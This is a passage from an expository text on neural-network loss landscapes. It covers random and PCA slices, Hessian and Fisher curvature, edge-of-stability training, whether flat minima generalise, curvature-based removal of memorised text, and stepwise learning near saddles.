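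Random slices also average out the curvature. Suppose a network has a million parameters, and its loss curves upwards with curvature 100 in ten directions, downwards with curvature 1 in fifty others, and not at all in the rest. The expected curvature along a random direction is the average over all of them, (10 × 100 − 50 × 1)/1,000,000, or about 0.001. The plot would show a shallow bowl, hiding the ten directions with curvature about a hundred thousand times greater and the fifty in which the loss goes down.

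This happens in real networks. Li, Li and Zhan plotted the loss of a 32-layer residual network after 10 passes through its data, and the loss rose on both sides along random directions. They then searched for and found a direction in which the loss fell on both sides. By the end of training, such directions were hard to find.

### A plane fitted to the training path

Random planes are also useless for showing the path of training, because the path runs almost perpendicular to them, so training hardly seems to move when drawn on the plane. The usual alternative is to fit the plane to the path by *principal component analysis*. One saves checkpoints during training, subtracts their average and finds the direction along which they are most spread out, which is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first. One then plots the loss on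 the plane that contains both directions and passes through the average checkpoint, and marks the point on the plane nearest to each checkpoint.

The resulting paths look simple. Li and colleagues reported that training paths lie in a space of very few dimensions, and attributed this to large, nearly convex regions of the surface. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) found that the first two components accounted for 92% to 97% of the variance in four training runs.

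Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein object that a random walk also looks smooth in such a plot. Suppose each step goes in a new random direction, with no loss surface to guide it. In a space of many dimensions, the steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the dot product of two positions depends only on how many steps they share. The position along the k-th principal component therefore varies as cos(πks), where s runs from 0 at the start of the walk to 1 at the end. This component accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. Because cos(2πs) = 2cos²(πs) − 1, the walk traces a smooth parabola in the plane of these two components.

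The shares that Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard measured should therefore be compared with 76%, not with zero. They are higher, which suggests that training was more directed than a random walk. But a smooth curve holding most of the variance is not evidence of a simple loss surface. The heights under the path can also mislead, because the checkpoints usually lie off the plane, so the loss drawn beneath a marked point isn't the model's loss at that checkpoint.

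### Slices of physics-informed networks

Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard applied all three kinds of slice to *physics-informed neural networks*. These networks take a position as input and output a physical quantity at that position, such as temperature. Training makes the output satisfy an equation, often without measured data. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard compared two losses: the square of the amount by which the output violates the equation, and an energy that is lowest at the correct solution.

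Their first problem was a one-dimensional equation. They trained 60 networks on it, covering both losses and three scales of initial weights, and the loss fell steadily along all 60 lines. On the second problem, a twisted elastic disc, the loss fell steadily along 18 of 20 lines. Both exceptions used the squared loss, and one had a flat stretch while the other had a small barrier.

The lines came from runs with the Adam optimiser. On the disc, plain gradient descent got stuck on the energy loss, whose lines had all been clean, but not on the squared loss. This fits Vlaar and Frankle's doubts about using a line to judge how hard training is.

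In random planes, both losses formed smooth bowls around the trained networks, and Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard describe them as well-conditioned, meaning that the curvature is similar in every direction. But their Hessian eigenvalues show that this isn't true of the whole surface, where a few directions were steep and nearly all the others were flat. When they chose a flat direction for the plane, the picture showed a straight trench with no end.

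They also tested the effect of noise by drawing 100 new random positions for every point in the picture. The energy loss then looked like pure noise, while the squared loss kept its bowl shape but with a rough surface. Using the same examples at every point shows the surface itself, while drawing fresh samples shows what a stochastic optimiser would encounter.

The networks were small, with 480 parameters in the first problem. Their design also guaranteed the right boundary values, so the loss needed no penalty terms to enforce them, which may explain some of the simplicity.

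### Summarising more than two dimensions

In *Visualizing Loss Functions as Topological Landscape Profiles*, Geniesse, Chen and colleagues (2024) cover more dimensions than a map can show. They take the three or four directions in which the loss curves most, compute the loss on a grid with 41 points per direction, and connect each grid point to its nearest neighbours. They then raise a threshold from the lowest loss upwards. The grid points below the threshold form separate regions, which appear at minima and join at saddle points. A *merge tree* records the loss at which each region appears and joins another. For the model abx, the tree would have two branches, one for each valley, that join at a loss of ½. The *topological landscape profile* draws the tree as a set of nested basins, each with a width proportional to the number of grid points it contains.

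They used the profiles to study physics-informed networks that fail when a wave in the problem moves too fast. At low speeds the networks had small errors and profiles shaped like funnels. At high speeds the errors were large, and the profiles were flatter bowls with more saddle points. Here the worse model had the flatter surface, because changing the parameters of a network that has not solved the equation raises its loss only slightly. Near the speed at which networks began to fail, five runs with different random seeds gave noticeably different profiles.

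A profile shows the number and depth of the basins found on the grid, but not where they lie. The number of evaluations also grows quickly. With 41 points per direction, it rises from 68,921 in three dimensions to about 2.8 million in four. Even four directions are very few for a large network, although choosing the most curved ones makes the plot less likely to miss the steep walls.

### Typical and worst-case directions in language models

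In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) drew slices through chat models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-7B. They added random noise of the same size to every parameter and measured how many benchmark tasks the model still got right. As the noise grew, scores hardly changed at first, then collapsed. Different random directions gave almost identical curves. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's coding scores along one direction.

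| Noise scale | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of coding tasks solved | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues call the region of stable scores a basin. Mathematics and general knowledge scores stayed exactly the same up to a noise scale of 0.0015. The coding score fell by 0.14 before the collapse, so its basin is not flat. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models had wider basins. The 0.5-billion-parameter model barely had one, and the 32-billion-parameter model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's.

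Part of the shape comes from the scoring. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one a probability of 0.9. If noise lowers this to 0.6, the model still picks the right answer, so its score doesn't change, but its loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51. When Chen and colleagues plotted likelihoods instead of scores, the surface was smooth, with no sudden edge. They argue that scoring doesn't explain the whole shape, because models inside the basin often worded their responses differently and still reached the right answer.

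Chen and colleagues also used gradients to search for the worst-case direction, the one that did the most damage, keeping its length equal to that of the random directions. Even the smallest step they plotted along it destroyed every capability they tested, unlike steps along the random directions.

Both results can be true because there are so many directions. Chen and colleagues conclude from 100,000 random samples, with 99% confidence, that over 90% of directions leave the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B unchanged at a noise scale of 0.01. Even if the true figure were 99.9999%, a direction that ruins the score could still exist. The noise scale is also uncertain, because the paper gives 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 in different places for closely related tests.

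The effect of fine-tuning depends on the data, because the data determines the direction in which the parameters move. Along the direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its developer's own long-context version, safety behaved much as it did under random noise. Along the direction from fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the basin was narrower. Along the direction from ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests, safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived. The distance moved is a poor warning sign here, since Chen and colleagues put the basin's radius at about 251 and one run on the harmful requests moved the parameters by only 0.071.

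They also prove a bound for any direction, including the worst. If one averages a model's score over random noise of scale σ, moving the parameters by a distance D changes the average by at most D/(σ√(2π)). With σ = 0.003, the bound allows a fall from a perfect score to zero at a distance of 0.0075. They use a tighter version to give a guaranteed region of about 0.01, but every fine-tuning run they list went further than that, so the bound guarantees nothing about those runs.

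Their training experiment is stronger evidence that basin width matters. They trained a 127-million-parameter model while adding noise to its parameters at each step, which widened its basin. Before fine-tuning, its loss on its original kind of text was slightly higher than an ordinary model's, 2.97 against 2.94. After both models were fine-tuned on Alpaca, its loss on the original kind of text was lower, 3.37 against 3.49, so it had forgotten less. This result comes from one small model.

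Comparing basin widths between different models requires more caution. Chen and colleagues did not use filter normalisation, so a rescaling like Kim's could change the width of a basin without changing any predictions. Their finding about model size could therefore partly reflect differences in weight scale.

### Choosing a slice for a practical question

A random slice is best suited to questions about random errors. Suppose an engineer wants to store a model's weights with fewer digits. If the rounding errors behave like random noise, a plot of the score against the size of the noise roughly shows how much rounding the model can tolerate. The engineer should still test the rounded model, since rounding errors may not be random.

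The most useful slice for studying fine-tuning is the line from the original parameters to the fine-tuned ones, with a separate curve for each ability that matters. If safety drops halfway along the line but coding doesn't, a smaller update in the same direction may be worth trying. Finding out what fine-tuning on other data would do requires fine-tuning a copy of the model on those data and testing it.

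A bowl in a random plane does not show that training has reached a minimum, or how steeply the loss rises in its steepest direction. Checking either requires the Hessian, or a search for directions in which the loss falls or rises most steeply. Repeated runs with different seeds and learning rates are better evidence of whether training was unstable than the shape of the loss along a line. When two models look different in a filter-normalised plot, only a test on new data can establish which one generalises better.

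## Curvature around the trained parameters and along the training path

A slice shows the curvature of the loss in one or two directions. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, covers every direction, but for most networks it is far too large to store. One image classifier that Li, Li and Zhan studied has 395,000 parameters, which is small by current standards, but its Hessian has about 156 billion entries and would take up more than 600 gigabytes of memory.

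### Measuring curvature one product at a time

Researchers get around this by computing only the product of the Hessian H with a chosen direction v. Write ∇L(θ) for the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss in all the parameters. For a small number ε,

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ)] / ε.

The product Hv is the rate at which the slopes change as the parameters move along v. For the model abx at (1, 1), increasing a by ε changes both slopes from 0 to about ε, so multiplying H by (1, 0) gives (1, 1). Standard software computes such *Hessian-vector products* exactly, and each takes only a few times as long as computing a gradient.

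To find the direction of greatest curvature, one can start with a random vector and multiply it by H repeatedly. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, until it points almost entirely in that direction. This is slow if the two largest eigenvalues are close. If they are 100 and 90, each multiplication shrinks the component along the second eigenvector by only a tenth relative to the component along the first, so it takes 44 multiplications to reduce the ratio between them to 1% of its starting value.

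The *Lanczos method* uses the same products but keeps all of them. It finds the combinations of v, Hv, H²v and so on that best approximate the eigenvectors, which only requires computing the eigenvectors of a small matrix with one row per product. If a Hessian's only eigenvalues were 100, 90 and 0, three products would be enough to find them, even with a billion parameters. Li, Li and Zhan used a routine of this kind from SciPy, a Python library, to find the five most positive and five most negative eigenvalues of their networks' Hessians. Repeating the method from several random vectors gives an estimate of the *spectrum*, the distribution of all the eigenvalues.

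The sum of the eigenvalues, called the *trace*, is easier to estimate. One takes a vector z of random +1s and −1s and computes its dot product with Hz. This always adds the diagonal entries of H, and the other entries cancel on average. At (1, 1), z = (1, 1) gives 4 and z = (1, −1) gives 0, so the average is 2, which is the trace. The trace and the sharpness can rank two models differently. A model with one eigenvalue of 100 is sharper than a model with a thousand eigenvalues of 1, but its trace is a tenth as large.

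### Many flat directions and a few steep ones

According to the review by Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard, most Hessian eigenvalues in machine-learning problems are close to zero, a few are large and positive, and some are often negative. Li, Li and Zhan found that even the most negative eigenvalues were small in magnitude.

One can see why the spectrum has this shape by splitting the Hessian in two. For the squared-error loss and a model with one output, it is

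H = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ + (1/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ − yᵢ)∇²fᵢ,

where fᵢ is the output on example i, ∇fᵢ lists its slopes in the parameters and ∇²fᵢ is its matrix of second derivatives. The first term never curves downwards, and each example adds at most one curved direction for each output. The second term shrinks as the model fits the data, and any negative curvature comes from it.

Suppose a network with 657,000 parameters and ten outputs fits 5,000 images perfectly. The second term is then zero, and the first has at most 50,000 positive eigenvalues, so at least 92% of the eigenvalues are zero. The model abx has a zero eigenvalue on its curve of minima for the same reason, since it has two parameters and only one example.

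The loss can change along a direction in which the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. For example, t⁴ rises on both sides of t = 0, but its second derivative there is zero, just as it is for a constant function.

### Fisher information

*Fisher information* measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its parameters. Unlike the Hessian, it does not depend on the correct answers. If p(y | x; θ) is the probability that the model gives to output y, the Fisher information matrix is

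F = average of ∇log p(y | x; θ) ∇log p(y | x; θ)ᵀ,

where x comes from the data and y is drawn at random from the model's own predictions. If the parameters move by a small step δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½δᵀFδ. A direction with a small Fisher value is therefore one in which the parameters can move with little effect on the predictions.

If a model chooses between two answers and its only parameter is the log-odds of the first, its Fisher information is p(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives the first answer. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so a small change to the parameter affects the model's predictions much less when the model is confident.

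Fisher information equals the first term of the Hessian for the usual classification loss, and also for squared error if the output is treated as the centre of a bell curve with variance 1. Fisher information and the Hessian therefore agree when the second term is zero, as at a perfect fit, but they can differ a lot elsewhere. At the origin of the abx surface, the Hessian has eigenvalues −1 and +1, but the Fisher information is zero because a small step of size t changes the output by at most about t².

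Drawing y from the model's predictions matters because, if we used the correct answers instead, a model that fitted them perfectly would have a gradient of zero on every example. At (1, 1), the matrix would then be all zeros, even though moving either parameter changes the output.

### The limit that a learning rate sets

Curvature determines which minima gradient descent can settle in. Near a minimum, the loss along an eigenvector is approximately ½Sx², where x is the distance from the bottom and S is the eigenvalue. The slope is Sx, so one step with learning rate η replaces x with

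x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x.

The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, so S must be below 2/η. Above that limit, every step overshoots the bottom and lands further away on the other side. If S is 20, each step multiplies x by −0.8 at a learning rate of 0.09, so the run converges, and by −1.2 at a learning rate of 0.11, so it diverges. In a bowl with many dimensions, each eigenvector has its own factor, and the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the first to cross the limit.

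The most common form of momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, which changes the limit to (2 + 2β)/η. At the typical setting of β = 0.9, the limit is 3.8/η.

On the curve of minima of the model abx, the sharpness is a² + b². It is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, so gradient descent can settle at the first point but not the second, although both compute f(x) = x. On the positive branch, it can settle only at minima between (0.22, 4.47) and (4.47, 0.22). A single fine-tuning step earlier sent the (10, 0.1) model far past its target because its sharpness was five times the limit.

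A run that starts near a sharp minimum may still settle at a flatter one. Suppose training starts at (5, 0.21), next to a minimum with sharpness of about 25, again with η = 0.1. The error ab − 1 changes sign at every step, and its magnitude at first grows by about half each time. After 12 steps the loss has risen from 0.001 to 8.4. It then falls, and by step 19 the parameters have almost stopped moving near (3.57, 0.28), where the sharpness is 12.8.

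This run recovers because finite steps only approximately conserve a² − b². Each step hardly changes this quantity while the error is small, but a single step at the peak of the oscillation removes 17% of it. The parameters become more balanced, and the sharpness falls below the limit. In a run that starts at (10, 0.101), the oscillations grow so fast that the run diverges.

### Training at the edge of stability

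Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness during training and found that even in successful runs it usually rises to the limit and stays there. They computed every step from the full dataset, so random batches could not have caused the oscillations.

One of their networks had two hidden layers and learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a learning rate of 1/300, its sharpness rose through almost the whole run without reaching the limit of 600. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues call this rise *progressive sharpening*. They then raised the learning rate to 0.01, which lowers the limit to 200. Soon after the sharpness passed 200, the parameters began to oscillate along the steepest eigenvector, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked, but training didn't diverge. The loss kept falling over the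 long run, with frequent short rises, while the sharpness stayed at 200 or just above it. They call this regime the *edge of stability*.

In another run, they let the sharpness settle at 200 and then reduced the learning rate so that the limit became 300. The sharpness immediately rose again and stopped only at the new limit. This is good evidence that the learning rate had been limiting it. If the network had reached a part of the surface where the sharpness no longer rises, changing the learning rate would not have restarted the rise.

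The effect was very large in VGG, an older image classifier, where the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 along the gradient flow. The usual advice is to keep the learning rate below 2 divided by the sharpness. For this network, that would have required a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps of gradient descent. With a learning rate of 0.16, training finished in 329 steps, so following the advice would have made it about 50 times slower.

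They saw the same behaviour in eleven small architectures and in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. Sharpening was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With the usual classification loss, the sharpness often fell at the end of training. This fits the p(1 − p) example, because confident predictions have little curvature. With random batches, the sharpness did not settle at a predictable value, although larger learning rates and smaller batches kept it lower.

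### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

These experiments left open why the oscillations do not keep growing until training fails. Later work found the answer in the third derivatives of the loss, which describe how the curvature changes. The model abx is a simple example. Suppose a stays fixed for a moment while b swings between 1/a + δ and 1/a − δ. The slope of the loss in a is b(ab − 1), which is aδ² + δ at one end of the swing and aδ² − δ at the other. The average slope is aδ², so on average gradient descent reduces a, and with it the sharpness a² + b².

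Suppose the parameters of a general network oscillate by a distance x along the eigenvector of largest curvature, and let S be the sharpness. The gradient then contains an extra term, ½x²∇S, which has the same sign on both sides of the swing. Each step therefore also moves the parameters towards lower sharpness, and larger swings strengthen this effect. Once the sharpness drops below 2/η, the oscillations shrink, progressive sharpening raises the sharpness again, and the cycle repeats.

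Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this into an equation for the average path. If only one eigenvalue has reached the limit, the equation is

dθ/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S],

where σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. To find σ², they required the sharpness to stay at 2/η, and only one value does that. Their derivation is informal, but they checked it on several architectures, including a vision transformer, a network that applies attention to patches of an image. The equation predicted both the average path of the parameters and the size of the oscillations, while ordinary gradient flow drifted away once the sharpness reached the limit.

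The equation separates two effects of the learning rate. A larger rate moves the parameters faster but also confines them to less sharp parts of the surface. The learning rate can therefore change which solution training reaches as well as how soon.

It also separates the measured loss into the loss at the average position and the extra loss, σ²/η, caused by oscillating across a valley. The loss never rises along the average path, so a spike can mean that the oscillations have temporarily grown rather than that the average position has become worse. Reducing the learning rate shrinks the oscillations and removes the extra loss, so a sudden drop in loss after a reduction does not show that the model has learned something new. But the analysis covers only training on the full dataset. With random batches, a spike may have other causes, such as an unusual batch. The equation is also less accurate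 at very large learning rates and after large spikes.

Adaptive optimisers adjust their own step size, which changes what the learning rate does. Cohen, Damian and colleagues first studied a simplified version of RMSProp, a relative of Adam that divides the learning rate by a running average of the gradient's size. When the parameters oscillate, the gradients grow and the steps shrink. Whatever the learning rate, the step size settles on average at 2/S, where S is the sharpness. This is the largest stable step size at that point. A higher learning rate instead pushes the parameters more strongly towards low sharpness. This often slows training at first but later allows larger steps, so the run can finish sooner.

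Researchers are still developing the theory, and progressive sharpening remains unexplained. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a simple function and proved that its training ends with a sharpness just below the limit of 2/η. They note that simpler systems often end further below the limit, as abx did when it finished at 12.8 with a limit of 20. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) uses the mathematics of abrupt changes in a system's behaviour to study the problem.

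### Do flat minima generalise better?

If the learning rate keeps training in flatter regions, it might also affect how well the model handles new data. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber suggested in the 1990s that flat minima should generalise better. The intuition is that the loss surface for new data differs slightly from the training loss surface, so its minimum may be in a different place. If that minimum lies 0.1 away from the trained parameters along an eigenvector, the model's loss on new data is 0.01 above the minimum when the curvature in that direction is 2, and 0.5 above it when the curvature is 100.

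The best-known evidence linking sharp minima to worse test performance came from Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues in 2016. Networks trained with large batches did worse on test data than networks trained with small batches, and the gap correlated with the sharpness of their minima. A large comparison of image classifiers by Jiang and colleagues in 2020 also found a strong correlation, though Dziugaite and colleagues objected that its method could hide cases where a measure fails.

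Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2017. The rescalings that leave a network's outputs unchanged can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp. For example, the model at (100, 0.01) has a sharpness of about 10,000, but it does exactly as well on any test as the one at (1, 1). Sharpness alone therefore can't determine how well a model generalises.

That does not rule out a correlation among trained models, since the scales training produces are not random. But part of any correlation could come from the scale of the weights, as in the slices where a penalty on large weights reversed which valley looked wider. In 2021, Kwon and colleagues responded with *adaptive sharpness*, which changes each weight in proportion to its size and records how much the loss rises. For abx, this replaces a and b with a(1 + s) and b(1 + t). On the curve of minima, the loss becomes ½[(1 + s)(1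 + t) − 1]², which is the same at every point, so rescaling does not affect the measure. They found that it correlated better with test results on small image datasets.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested this measure on larger models. They ranked models by adaptive sharpness and by test error, then calculated the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They used vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs; classifiers fine-tuned from CLIP, an image model pretrained on captions; and copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They also trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with a training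 error of at most 1%, because sharpness is easier to interpret close to a minimum.

| Models | What varied | Did flatter models do better on new data? |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers, ImageNet | Augmentation, weight penalty, dropout | No; the correlation was near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP classifiers, ImageNet | Learning rate, training length and other settings | No; flatter models did worse on unusual images |
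| 50 BERT models | Random seed only | No; the correlation was at most 0.04 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, augmentation and other settings | Within groups trained with similar augmentation, but not across groups |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | The same settings | No, even within groups |

A lack of variation is unlikely to explain the result for BERT. On one set of difficult sentences, the error of these models ranged from 45% to 95%, yet sharpness did not separate the better models from the worse ones.

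The learning rate offers a partial explanation. Higher learning rates generally led to flatter models, both on CIFAR-10 and among the CLIP classifiers. When a residual network is trained from scratch, a high learning rate can also improve generalisation, so flatness and test accuracy rise together. In fine-tuning, a high learning rate can damage useful features the model already has, so the flatter model handles unusual images worse. Sharpness may therefore reflect how a model was trained without causing its accuracy.

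Andriushchenko and colleagues also show that the right measure of flatness depends on the data. They studied a linear model whose weights are each a product of two parameters, like ab. With suitable scaling, the average rise in loss over random parameter changes depends on the sum of the sizes of the weights, while the largest rise depends only on the size of the largest weight. For example, a model with weights (1, 0) is flatter than one with weights (0.6, 0.6) by the average measure, with a sum of 1 against 1.2, but sharper by the worst-case measure, with a maximum of 1 against 0.6. The average measure is the better guide when only a few features matter, and the worst-case measure is better when many matter about equally.

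Training methods that seek flatness directly still provide an argument for it. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) computes each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher, and it often improves test accuracy. This supports using SAM, but it does not show that the flatter of two finished models is better.

Despite these results, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard repeat in their 2026 review the general claim that flat minima often tend to generalise better. Cohen, Damian and colleagues left generalisation out of their work on central flows, partly because the best generalisation usually also requires small random batches. The results from ImageNet, CLIP and BERT are evidence against using sharpness to choose between two models.

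### Curvature and memorised examples

Curvature may be more informative about whether a model has memorised particular examples. If a model relies on very specific weights to reproduce a passage, a small change to those weights can destroy its recall, so the loss on that passage is sharp. Other researchers keep the parameters fixed and study curvature over the input. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies this to image generators that learn to remove noise. As the model began to memorise during training, the curvature on held-out images diverged from the curvature on training images. But the curvature at a single image did not show how many copies of it were in the training data.

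Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, average curvature over parameters across many examples, which reverses the usual link between memorisation and high curvature. Suppose the loss on each of 100 examples has curvature 1 in a direction they all share and curvature 10 in a direction private to that example. In the average loss, the shared direction still has curvature 1, but each private direction has curvature 10/100, or 0.1. Weights that serve one memorised passage are therefore among the flat directions, while those that many texts use remain steep.

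To find these directions in a language model, Merullo and colleagues used an approximation of the Fisher information called K-FAC. A weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 10,000 columns has a Fisher matrix with 1.6 million billion entries. K-FAC replaces it with two much smaller matrices:

F ≈ G ⊗ A.

A is the average of aaᵀ, where a is the vector of activations going into the weight matrix, and G is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient at the matrix's output. In this example, A and G have 116 million entries in total. The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of G multiplies a full copy of A. The approximation treats activations and gradients as independent. Each eigenvector u of G then pairs with each eigenvector v of A to give a direction uvᵀ in the weight matrix, and the curvature along that direction is the product of the two eigenvalues.

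They estimated A and G from about 20 million tokens for OLMo-2, a family of language models whose training data are public. To compute the gradients, they sampled the next token from the model's own predictions, as the definition of Fisher information requires. They wrote the weight matrices as sums of these directions, kept those with the most curvature, enough to account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they edited two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

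The first test used training passages that the original model continued word for word for 48 tokens after a 64-token prompt. The second used famous historical quotations, which were not used to choose the edit. Merullo and colleagues also tried two other methods. Singular value decomposition (SVD) removes the components of a matrix that contribute least to its size, without using any data. BalancedSubnet uses a list of memorised passages to learn which weights to switch off. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures the damage to predictions on other text.

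| Edit to the 7-billion-parameter model | Passages still recited exactly | Quotations still recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

K-FAC generalised much better than BalancedSubnet to text that neither method had seen. But SVD did almost as well as K-FAC without measuring curvature, so these numbers alone don't show that curvature was necessary. The difference between K-FAC and SVD was clearer in the 1-billion-parameter model, which still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% after SVD.

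An experiment on images gave stronger evidence. It used a vision transformer trained on photographs, 10% of which had random labels that the model could only learn by memorising. After the K-FAC edit, the model reproduced 3.5% of these random labels, down from 81.6%, and gave the correct label for 66.5% of the same photographs, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. SVD removed just as many random labels but recovered only 58.9% of the correct ones and barely improved accuracy on new images.

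### What else the edit removes

Removing the flat directions also damaged some abilities that most people would not call memorisation. The table shows how much of its original score the edited language model kept in each group of tests.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
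| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and set up the correct sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. Its score on university-level mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions from the same benchmark hardly changed. In factual recall, it mostly kept its accuracy on common relations such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%.

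For rare facts, this fits the averaging argument, since few training texts use the weights that store them. Arithmetic is harder to interpret because the model may have memorised many individual sums, or it may use a precise general procedure that relies on weights few other tasks need. Both would appear as flat directions in the average loss, and Merullo and colleagues say their results do not settle which is right. Telling them apart would require tracing how the model computes a sum, using its activations as well as the curvature.

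The edit is not a reliable way to delete private or copyrighted text. When the researchers altered the positions of the prompts, the average length of text the edited model recited rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, and they warn that further training may bring memorised text back. They also needed examples of memorised passages to decide which layers to edit. Developers who use the method should therefore test recitation again after any further training, and test arithmetic and rare facts before releasing the edited model.

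## Why learning comes in steps, and how to find steps that a smooth loss curve hides

When training starts at (0.1, 0.1), the model abx learns slowly at first because that point is near a saddle. A larger network can pass near several saddles in one training run. Its loss stays almost level near each saddle and drops quickly between saddles.

### A network whose training can be solved exactly

Saxe and colleagues worked out the whole course of training for a linear network with one hidden layer. They used singular value decomposition to split the relation between inputs and outputs into separate *patterns*. Each pattern pairs a combination of inputs with a combination of outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together in the data.

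The solution needs several assumptions. The loss is the squared error, the learning rate is small enough for training to follow gradient flow, and the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. The initial weights are small and of equal size in both layers, and each pattern starts with its own combination of hidden neurons. Each pattern then behaves like a separate copy of the model abx with target s. If u = ab is how much of a pattern the network has learned,

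τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where t counts gradient steps on the full data and τ is one divided by the learning rate. At first, u grows in proportion to its own size, so a pattern that starts near zero stays near zero for a while. It grows fastest when the network has learned half of it, which happens at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1),

where u₀ is its starting size. With τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, the network half-learns a pattern of strength 4 at t = 1.04 and a pattern of strength 1 at t = 3.45. If the data contain just these two patterns, the loss is ½(4 − u₁)² + ½(1 − u₂)², and it falls in two steps.

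| Time | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 8.50 | 8.28 | 3.12 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.001 |

Between t = 1.5 and t = 2, training passes near the point where the network has learned all of the strong pattern and none of the weak one. All the slopes are zero there, but the loss would fall if the network began to learn the weak pattern, so the point is a saddle. In this kind of network, every point with zero slope is either a global minimum or a saddle.

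Smaller initial weights take training closer to the saddles and lengthen the waits. With u₀ = 0.000001, the half-learning times become 1.90 and 6.91, so the gap between them doubles from about 2.4 to 5.0.

In practice, initial weights are random and do not give each pattern its own hidden neurons. Saxe and colleagues therefore simulated linear networks starting from small random weights, and the formula was still a good approximation. It also roughly matched a network with tanh neurons, which flatten out for large inputs, though they warned that the match probably depends on the task.

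### Broad distinctions before fine ones

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) used the same equations to study how a network learns about living things. The input names an item, such as a canary, and the output lists its properties. Their network learned to tell animals from plants before it could tell birds from fish.

A small version shows why. Suppose that a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow. The animals move and the plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The data then contain four patterns, and the formula gives these times for u₀ = 0.001:

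| Pattern | Strength | Half-learning time |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 1.49 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.15 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 3.45 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 3.45 |

The distinction between animals and plants is stronger because more of the data reflects it. While the network can identify a salmon as an animal but cannot yet tell it from a canary, its score for "a salmon flies" rises from near zero to about 0.38, although no training example contains that claim. The score then falls back towards zero. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to the false beliefs that children hold between stages of development.

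These steps come from the hidden layer. Like the model wx, a network that connects inputs directly to outputs has no saddles. Under the same assumptions about the data, it learns all four patterns at the same relative rate and is halfway through each at t = 0.69. If it starts from zero, its score for whether salmon can fly stays at zero throughout training, whereas the network with a hidden layer temporarily gives a positive score. Both networks finish with the same response surface.

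### How many steps make a smooth curve

With more patterns, the steps overlap. Suppose a network has to learn 31 patterns with strengths 1, 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 4. It half-learns the strongest at t = 1.04 and the next at t = 1.06. A pattern of strength s takes 2.2/s units of time to go from 10% to 90% learned, which is at least seven times the gap between its half-learning time and the next pattern's. Many patterns are being learned at once, so the total loss falls smoothly after the initial wait.

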